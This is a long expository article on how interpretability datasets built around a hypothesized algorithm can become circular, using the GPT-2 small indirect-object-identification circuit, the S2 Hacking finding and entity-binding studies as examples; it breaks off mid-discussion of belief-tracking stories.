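# Circularity in interpretability datasets built around a hypothesized algorithm

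## How a circuit study builds its dataset

Researchers studying how a language model performs a task usually begin by writing prompts, often several hundred short texts that pose the same kind of question. These prompts represent the task in every later experiment. Circularity arises when the researchers already expect a particular algorithm and write, select or restrict the prompts to suit it. Quite different algorithms may give the same answers as the expected one on such prompts. If so, the results will agree with the expectation whichever algorithm the model uses.

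The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to restate what a trained neural network computes as steps a person can follow. Its experiments depend on a few ideas about how language models work.

### Tokens, heads and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as "Mary" is a single token for many models, while a rare name or a long number may take up several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

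*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how a model processes text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and places it in the residual stream, a shared memory that runs from input to output. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to what is already there. Most layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. One part of a head determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and another determines what it copies from them. MLP layers transform the information already at a position.

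Much of the early work on these components concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a task. They test this causal claim by intervening on the model while it runs.

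Activation patching is the basic technique. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation (the numerical output) of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can detect. Both prompts call for a city, so a component that only encodes that a city should come next has nearly the same activation in both, and patching it changes little.

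Ablation removes a component's specific contribution. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) notes that some projects overwrite the component's activation with zeros, some with its average over a dataset, and some with its value on a different prompt. Zeros and averages may push the model into a state that no real prompt would produce, which is one argument for using the value from a different prompt.

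Researchers often measure the effect of an intervention with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Suppose a prompt should end in "Mary" and the likely mistake is "John". If "Mary" scores 15.0 and "John" scores 11.5, the logit difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". A component that raises both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure separates the choice between the two names from the general expectation that some name comes next.

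Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a normalised version:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which activations from an altered prompt have replaced the model's own. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the proposed circuit 2.7, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's, or fall below 0 if it is smaller than the empty circuit's. Researchers calculate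 all three logit differences on the task dataset, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful on other kinds of prompts.

### From a behaviour to an algorithm

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues described the usual workflow, generalising from several earlier studies. Their running example is Hanna, Liu and Variengien's study of GPT-2 small.

The researchers choose a behaviour to study. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers mostly prefer a clearly defined behaviour like this one, because a vague one would yield a mix of circuits that is harder to interpret. Explaining a model's behaviour on all its inputs has worked only for some very small models.

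Researchers write a dataset that elicits the behaviour, such as many sentences about events that begin and end in the same century. They also write a corrupted dataset, whose sentences favour no particular ending, to supply activations for patching.

They choose a measure. In this case it is the probability of the endings above "17" minus the probability of the rest.

To look for a circuit, researchers first choose its units, which may be whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or heads at particular token positions. They then run many patching experiments to remove the units and connections that make little difference to the measure. Conmy and colleagues automated this stage with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes a connection whenever corrupting it changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On the "greater than" task, ACDC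 kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that ACDC can replace the manual search, but weaker evidence that the circuit is right, because the comparison was with the circuit researchers had found by hand.

Finally, they work out what each remaining component does and, from that, name an algorithm. In the example, early components respond to the "17" and later ones raise the scores of larger numbers.

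Conmy and colleagues add that researchers repeat this sequence, with a slightly different dataset or scale, until the explanation satisfies them. Repeating it can expose a mistake if the new prompts produce something the old explanation did not predict. It can also lead the researchers to settle on whichever prompts make the explanation look cleanest, and the workflow has no rule for telling these two cases apart.

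Rai and colleagues describe a similar procedure three years later, with more of it automated. They note that a task is a human concept without a formal specification, so the dataset of inputs and expected outputs serves as one. Current methods score every connection on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 0.8, on held-out test prompts. Testing on held-out prompts guards against a circuit that fits only the particular names or numbers used in the search. But these prompts typically come from the same templates, so they share the templates' limits. Rai and colleagues call the procedure "hypothesis-driven" because researchers who use it assume that a single mechanism handles the whole task.

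### The indirect object identification study

The best-known example of this approach is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

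Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for two names and, in most cases, a place and an object. One template is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the final [A] is the answer. Each template had two versions, one mentioning the subject first and the other the indirect object. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object was one token long.

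Across 100,000 such prompts, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. For contrast, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and no answer stood out. In most of their patching experiments, they replaced activations with ones from these three-name sentences. In their ablations, they replaced a head's output with its average over three-name sentences of the same template. An average over the original prompts would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice, because every one of those prompts repeats a name.

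Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the "Mary and John" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous Token | 2 | copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention |
| Induction | 4 | detect the same repetition by way of that following token |
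| S-Inhibition | 4 | at the end of the prompt, steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | copy the name they attend to, mostly "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | contribute little normally; most copy names once the Name Movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues summarised the circuit as a three-step algorithm that finds all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), drops any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name.

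"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that the circuit alone had an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model, but it was easier to show that it lacked parts the model uses. The paper also reports a search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the full circuit and the whole model differently, which found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The analysis left the MLP layers running, and ablating all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task.

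Wang and colleagues needed both name orders for the experiment that separated two signals in the output of the S-Inhibition heads. They patched in the heads' output from a sentence with the same names in the opposite order, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". When they instead used a sentence with different names in the same order, it fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser degree which name it was.

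### Where the choices enter, and the reasons for them

Wang and colleagues made three choices that recur in circuit studies. The first was to use prompts that fit the algorithm. They say they picked the task partly because it admits an interpretable algorithm, which they first describe as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The algorithm they later attribute to the circuit removes the repeated name instead. In all 15 templates the subject of the last clause is the repeated name, so the two rules always give the same answer and accuracy on these prompts cannot distinguish them. They also tried some prompts that repeat both names, but did not work out how the circuit behaves on them.

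Researchers write prompts this way so they can tell what caused a change in the output. If two sentences differ only in their names, a change in the output after patching must come from the names. Samples of free text would differ in topic, length and grammar all at once, so researchers couldn't attribute the effect to any one of them.

The choice of task also selects for correct answers, though less openly. Wang and colleagues report no rule for discarding prompts that the model gets wrong, but they chose a task that it nearly always gets right by their measure. They then averaged over all prompts, so the few failures hardly affect the result. Their measure is also lenient, since it compares the right name with a single wrong one, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on its own set of IOI prompts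 at 79.7%. Even on the original templates, the failures are not spread evenly. The post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* covers all 9 million prompts with the subject named first and reports that the model fails for some of the names, including Lisa.

Selection also has a sound motive. Rai and colleagues hold that a circuit study makes sense only for behaviour that the model reliably shows. GPT-2 small answered none of their addition prompts correctly, so there was no addition ability for a circuit to explain. Weak performance can also make faithfulness scores unstable. In one of their tests, a model had to recall which object was in which coloured box and was right 57.0% of the time. The full model's logit difference was almost equal to the empty circuit's, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. Two random resamplings of the same test prompts could then give scores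 about 122 percentage points apart, and Rai and colleagues dropped the comparison.

The restriction to one-token items has the most practical motive of the three. Wang and colleagues treat a head at a particular position, such as the second "John", as a unit and average its activation over many prompts from one template. This works only if the second "John" is at the same position in every prompt. A three-token name in the first slot would shift every later token by two positions, and the average would mix activations at names with activations at verbs and commas. For the same reason, Rai and colleagues make each altered prompt the same length as its original.

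One-token answers also make scoring simple, since the researcher only has to read one set of logits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives this as one of its reasons for choosing IOI, along with templates that vary in controlled ways and an existing literature to compare against. A model produces a multi-token answer over several steps, so Rai and colleagues kept the numbers and answers in their addition task to one token to keep the mechanisms for writing the remaining tokens out of the addition circuit.

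## When a dataset cannot contradict the hypothesis

A result supports one algorithm over a rival only if the two predict different results on the study's dataset. If they predict the same results on every prompt, the study is circular with respect to that rival, because it would have produced the same results whichever algorithm the model follows.

Whether a dataset is circular therefore depends on which rival algorithm the hypothesis is compared with. Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts can rule out "output the first name in the sentence", since their templates put the answer first in one version and second in the other. They cannot rule out "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", which on these prompts always gives the same answer as the hypothesized algorithm, dropping the repeated name. Because the definition covers every kind of measurement, a dataset on which two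 algorithms give the same answers can still distinguish them if they predict different effects of, say, patching a particular head.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "equivalence class" for the hypotheses that a given set of observations and experiments cannot separate. Its example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if every change of sentiment in a text dataset comes with a change of topic, a method that learns concepts from those changes cannot recover sentiment and topic separately.

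### Narrow and broad claims

A narrow dataset can support a narrow claim. Researchers can test the claim that "on sentences from these 15 templates, GPT-2 small prefers the name that appears once" by generating more sentences from those templates. The claim that "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by dropping repeated names" is broader, because an algorithm also applies to sentences outside the templates. To support it, researchers need sentences on which other plausible algorithms would behave differently.

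Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for experiments that change a model's activations. If researchers alter an activation and the model starts refusing harmful requests, they may conclude that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Likewise, ablating a circuit shows how the model's behaviour changes on the prompts in the dataset, for that type of ablation.

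### Three rules for one sentence

A constructed example shows how easily rules can coincide. Suppose a model might complete IOI sentences by one of three rules:

- **Drop duplicated names:** remove every name that occurs more than once and output what remains.
- **Differ from the last name:** output the name that differs from the last one mentioned.
- **Least frequent name:** output the name that occurs least often.

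The two longest of the three prompts below follow patterns that Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues devised in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to challenge the algorithm that Wang and colleagues had proposed.

| Prompt | Drop duplicated names | Differ from the last name | Least frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
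| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary smiled. John gave a drink to | no name left | Mary | tie |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary smiled. Mary waved. John gave a drink to | no name left | Mary | John |

All three rules agree only on the first prompt, the kind Wang and colleagues used to find their circuit. On the second, only "differ from the last name" gives an answer. Only the third separates "drop duplicated names" from "least frequent name". On average, GPT-2 small still prefers the recipient's name on both longer kinds of prompt, which counts against those two rules as stated.

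Varying the sentence does not guarantee that a prompt will separate the rules. Wang and colleagues also wrote sentences with an extra mention of the giver, so that "John" appears three times and "Mary" once. These look as different from the original templates as the second prompt does, but all three rules still give "Mary". The prompts in the table also fail to separate some rival rules. "Output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" and "differ from the last name" both give "Mary" every time. A prompt that would separate them is "When John and Mary went to the store, John thanked Mary and gave a drink to", where the subject is "John" but the last name is "Mary".

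The table depends on the exact wording of the algorithm. "Remove all names that are duplicated" leaves no names in the third prompt. Nainani and colleagues instead took the algorithm to suppress the most frequently repeated name, and so expected it to output "John". If researchers settle such details only after seeing the model's answer, they can fit the rule to almost any result. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that researchers should not be able to patch it easily whenever new data contradict it.

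### How much a prompt counts

Bayes' theorem puts a number on the difference between prompts that discriminate and prompts that do not:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The odds compare two rules, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one rule divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose "drop duplicated names" and "differ from the last name" both predict "Mary" on a thousand base IOI prompts, with the same small error rate. Whatever the model answers on a prompt, that answer is equally probable under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio for the whole set is the product of these ratios, which is also 1. A researcher who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards, even if the model got every prompt right.

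Now take ten prompts like the second in the table. "Differ from the last name" predicts "Mary", and allowing for slips, say it does so with 90% probability. "Drop duplicated names" leaves no name, so suppose that the model guesses between the two and says "Mary" 50% of the time. If it answers "Mary" on nine of the ten, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.5⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 40

The answers to these ten prompts shift the odds by about 40 to 1 in favour of "differ from the last name". Seven answers of "Mary" would instead have shifted the odds by about 2 to 1 towards "drop duplicated names", and five answers by about 165 to 1.

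The calculation treats the ten prompts as independent. If they share one template and differ only in their names, a quirk of that template could produce all nine successes, and the evidence would be weaker than 40 to 1. The thousand base prompts are uninformative only because both rules predict the same error rate. If one rule predicted 1% errors and the other 5%, a thousand prompts would separate them easily, provided the researchers kept the errors.

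More data of the same kind will not solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistical practice can handle, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. Explanations that fit the observed data equally well may differ arbitrarily on unseen data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish how well an explanation fits the data available when researchers devised it from how well it fits later data. They call the second fruitfulness and count it among the most important grounds for choosing between explanations.

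Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a case from a larger model in *Would this change your answer?*. Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. The model may have misread the arithmetic, or it may have ignored the arithmetic and relied on the names "max" and "min". Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so only the second explanation predicts that the mistake should disappear. After the renaming, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought it back, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so renaming alone does not explain the drop. The results are evidence about which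 features of the prompt drive the error, and Karvonen and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal computation.

### Four ways a dataset can favour its hypothesis

Researchers sometimes use "circular" for several faults that call for different remedies.

**Agreement by design** occurs when researchers write prompts in which two features always go together. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and a toy dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the model chooses the masculine article "el". On this dataset, the neuron could encode either "doctor" or "male". If it encodes "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it encodes "male", the model is expressing the person's gender. A sentence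 about a man who is not a doctor would show which one it encodes. Similarly, in the IOI templates, the repeated name is always both the subject of the last clause and the last name mentioned.

**Selection on the outcome** occurs when researchers keep or group cases according to how they responded. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after a treatment. When researchers group the neurons by their rate before the treatment, they find that the initially quiet ones became more active. This can happen without any treatment effect, because some neurons just happened to be quiet at first and later return towards their average. In circuit studies, keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly also selects on the outcome. If two algorithms differ mainly in the mistakes they make, this filter removes the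 prompts that would distinguish them.

A dataset has a **restricted range** when it leaves out whole kinds of input. If all names are single tokens, researchers can't distinguish a model that drops repeated names from one that drops repeated tokens. Two different names that begin with the same token would distinguish them, but a list of single-token names can't include such a pair. Researchers can't fix this problem by recombining the names on their list, as they can with agreement by design.

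**Double dipping** is the practice of using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace concern about it to at least the 1940s. Double dipping does the most damage when effects are weak. In one of their simulations, they picked the highest-scoring of several candidates and calculated the standard 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval included the true value less than 1% of the time when there was no real signal, and 88.8% of the time when the signal was strong, because the highest-scoring candidate was then nearly always the best one.

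In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 brain-imaging papers that used functional MRI in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and couldn't tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may be small or the claim may rest on other evidence.

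Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed how large the distortion can be. They used all the data from brain scans of people judging pictures to select small volumes of tissue whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a program on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It seemed to identify both the type of picture and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the volumes using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the judgement, and to about 75% for the type of picture. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it makes findings look more consistent with the criterion researchers used to select the data.

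Selecting data is harmless if, when there is no real effect, the result is statistically independent of the selection rule. Testing on new data is the simplest way to ensure this, but it prevents only double dipping, which is using the same data for selection and testing. Held-out prompts have the same gaps as the old ones if researchers produce them with the same templates, filter or token restriction.

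Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" in another sense, for studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test the new hypothesis against a model built from what researchers already know. He estimates that this has affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. In effect, these studies never calculated the likelihood ratio between the new hypothesis and the most obvious alternative, the model built from existing knowledge.

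### What causal experiments rescue

Circuit researchers can rightly reply that they do not rely on the model's answers alone, and that ablation and patching can contradict a hypothesis even on a handful of templates.

If the three Name Mover heads alone copied the answer to the output, ablating them should have badly damaged the model's performance. But the logit difference fell by only 5%, and when Wang and colleagues looked for the reason, they found the Backup Name Movers.

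Wang and colleagues also distinguished between two algorithms that give the same answers on every IOI prompt. The Duplicate Token and Induction heads could pass on either which name occurred twice or where it first occurred. Patching in these heads' output from sentences that changed the position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore pass on mainly a position, which the researchers found using only prompts from their templates.

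Wang and colleagues' study is not entirely circular, but patching can separate two accounts only if the prompts that supply the activations vary in the relevant way. In the original IOI sentences, only the giver's name occurs twice, and in the three-name sentences no name does, so exchanging activations between them cannot show how the circuit handles a second mention of the recipient. When Wang and colleagues tried prompts that mention the recipient twice, they noticed that the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second mention, and they wrote that this pattern was beyond their analysis.

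The evidence about which components matter has held up better than the algorithm. Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the two longer kinds of prompt. Both circuits contained every component of the original and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. The heads that Wang and colleagues found evidently matter beyond the original templates, even though the rule "drop duplicated names" gives no answer on these prompts.

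Even the components may depend on the researchers' settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, ran circuit discovery for the IOI task in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. This figure probably overstates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a very small circuit can't overlap much with a very large one on this measure. But among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers were most involved. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed more often, at 38%, so the method does find something real.

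Getting from components to an algorithm requires a further argument. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) distinguish the effect of an intervention from the reason that effect identifies a particular mechanism. Of the ten interpretability papers they audited, five used scores such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions it needs, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common this practice is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that large networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so causal experiments may support more than one account of the mechanism.

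Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, training networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking for each of the two cases in which exactly one is true.

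Méloux and colleagues took candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both matched perfectly, each in several places. A perfect score on a causal test therefore did not single out one algorithm, even though the test covered every possible input. These networks are tiny, and nobody has done such an exhaustive search on a language model. The two exclusive-or algorithms also give the same answer on every input, so no input can distinguish them by their outputs. The rules proposed for IOI do give different answers on ordinary sentences, and researchers can write those sentences before running any patching experiments.

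## Prompts written to fit the expected algorithm

After describing their circuit, Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small tells the two people apart by detecting which name occurs twice, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. They wrote such prompts by inserting a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day" or "Mary was tired", into their templates. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the giver's name, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

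| Sentences | Average logit difference | Average probability of the recipient's name | Prompts on which the model preferred the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control sentences made the model slightly more accurate, so the extra text does not lower accuracy by itself. The drop in the last row must come from repeating the recipient's name, which supports the idea that repetition affects the answer.

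The same row fits the stated algorithm less well. The algorithm leaves no name to choose in such sentences, so a model that followed it would presumably pick between John and Mary roughly at random. The tested model preferred the giver on 23.4% of the prompts, far more often than before but well below half.

Wang and colleagues presented these sentences as a modest demonstration that knowing a circuit helps researchers find inputs on which a model fails. They conceded that someone could have found the sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. They tested only the full model on them, so nobody yet knew whether the 26 heads in the circuit would fail in the same way.

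### Testing the circuit outside its templates

Nainani and colleagues ran that test in 2024 with their two longer kinds of prompt, which they named after the number of times the indirect object (IO), here "Mary", occurs:

- DoubleIO prompts insert one remark about the recipient before the final clause, such as "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice.
- TripleIO prompts insert two remarks, such as "Mary was happy" and "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice.

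They adapted the 15 original templates, generated 200 prompts of each kind, and ran both the full model and the original circuit on them.

| Measure | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference of the original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness of the original circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

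Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without the correction for an empty circuit.

The full model performs worse with each extra mention of "Mary", while the circuit's performance hardly changes. On TripleIO prompts, which the hypothesized algorithm cannot solve, the average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, "Mary", for the full model and about 24 to 1 for the circuit.

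The size of the model's own drop is less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues also added one mention of the recipient and measured an average logit difference of 1.23, compared with 2.118 for DoubleIO. Their added sentences stand alone, while most of the DoubleIO ones are clauses attached to the opening sentence, so the wording probably matters as well as the number of names. Nainani and colleagues also report that the model prefers the recipient on DoubleIO prompts about 89% of the time. A logit difference of 2.1 converts to a probability of 89%, so this figure is probably not a count of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model preferred the recipient on 76.6% of prompts.

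### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's unexpected success to the procedure for testing it. They call the effect S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject, "John".

The circularity begins with the search for the circuit. In the original templates, "John" is the only name that occurs twice, so the second "John" is the only token where the repetition-detecting heads can pass on useful information. Patching the routes from other tokens to these heads had little effect on the output, so the circuit leaves those routes out.

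The circuit test then replaces the signals on every omitted route with averages, including any signal from a second "Mary". This removes nothing important on the original templates, because those sentences contain no second "Mary".

A DoubleIO prompt repeats both "Mary" and "John". In the full model, head 3.0, a Duplicate Token head, attends about equally to the two repetitions. In the circuit, ablation cuts the route from the second "Mary", so this head responds mainly to the repetition of "John".

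The imbalance spreads to later heads. Two Induction heads, 5.5 and 5.9, also treat the two repetitions about equally in the full model but favour "John" in the circuit. They and the Duplicate Token heads feed head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, which splits its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention in the circuit. The S-Inhibition heads therefore steer the Name Mover heads away from "John" and the Name Movers copy "Mary" to the output.

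The ablation thus supplies the information that the algorithm lacks. The algorithm has no way to choose between two repeated names, but the ablation always suppresses the repetition of the recipient's name. It also suppresses a third "Mary", so the circuit does about as well on TripleIO prompts as on the original ones.

S2 Hacking also explains why the original test could not reveal the problem. The circuit lacks the routes that would carry the repetition of "Mary", but "Mary" never repeats in the original dataset, so circuits with and without those routes should score much the same on it. The faithfulness of 0.895 was accurate for that dataset but didn't reflect the missing routes. The problem showed up as scores well above 1 on the new prompts. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit still gave the right answers would have taken the results on those prompts as a success.

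### The same heads, a different algorithm

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the connections the circuit had omitted. For DoubleIO, they restored ten that carry information from the second "Mary". This lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, because the S-Inhibition heads now also received a signal to steer away from "Mary". A faithful circuit has to include these connections even though they hurt its performance, since the full model has them.

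The repair was only partly successful. The old circuit's logit difference was 0.60 above the model's 2.118, and the new circuit's was 0.50 below it. The gain for TripleIO was much clearer. Adding another ten connections for the third "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference from 3.174 to 0.974, much closer to the model's 1.227.

The new circuits keep all 26 original heads and expand the original 110 connections to 120 and 130. Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and added to it, so the 92% and 85% overlaps in connections partly reflect their procedure.

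The evidence about the heads is stronger. Working backwards from the output, they also repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the new prompts. The Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads from the original circuit again had the largest effects, and no other head had a direct effect large enough to count as a new Name Mover.

Nainani and colleagues read these results favorably, arguing that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well because the model solves unfamiliar versions of the task with the same parts in the same roles.

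Neither wording of the algorithm predicts the model's preference for the recipient on both kinds of prompt, so the results are evidence against it. Knowing which heads take part was not enough to determine what they compute together.

The position and name signals that Wang and colleagues found in the output of the S-Inhibition heads suggest one reason. When they supplied each signal in its original, reversed or (for the name signal) uninformative form, the results fit a simple sum:

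logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when uninformative. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The formula describes a weighted push away from one name, whereas the algorithm removes a name from a list.

If suppression is a matter of degree, each repeat of "Mary" should add a push in the opposite direction. This fits the model's falling logit difference but does not explain why the push away from "John" remains stronger. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 and Induction head 6.9 already strongly favour the second "John" in the full model, where both repetitions are visible, and nobody has shown why.

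Both the full model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the recipient comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store". Nainani and colleagues suspect that head 2.2, a Previous Token head, causes this because it attends mostly to information about whichever name appeared first. They left the details to later work, and their evidence for this head consists of attention patterns and estimated effects. The original algorithm doesn't use the order of the names, and neither do the simple alternatives that give "Mary" on these prompts, such as "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause". It may not be possible to describe the model accurately with a short rule.

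### Why short lists pointed to position

The study of entity binding went wrong in a different way. Binding means keeping track of which things in a text belong together. To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". It cannot have learned this connection in training, so the connection must be in its activations while it reads.

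Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding mostly with lists of two people and the countries they live in. They proposed that the model attaches a matching label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. To test this, they estimated the average difference between the labels of the first and second pairs, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. If the model uses these labels to match people with countries, this change should make it match each person with the wrong country.

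LLaMA 30B answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly before the swap and 0% to 3% after it. Swapping the labels on the people as well restored accuracy to 97% to 99%, and random changes of the same kind had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt described the labels as abstract and did not claim that the model looks up an answer by its place in the text. When they altered the model's information about each item's position, they found little change. But they numbered the labels by the order of the pairs, and later researchers took up the idea of order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a small part of the activations that mainly encodes order and causally affects binding. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) concluded that models track entities by "tracking the position of the correct entity".

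The most striking evidence for position came from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believes a container holds. In one pair of stories, the answer to the first is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer, "tea", is the first drink mentioned.

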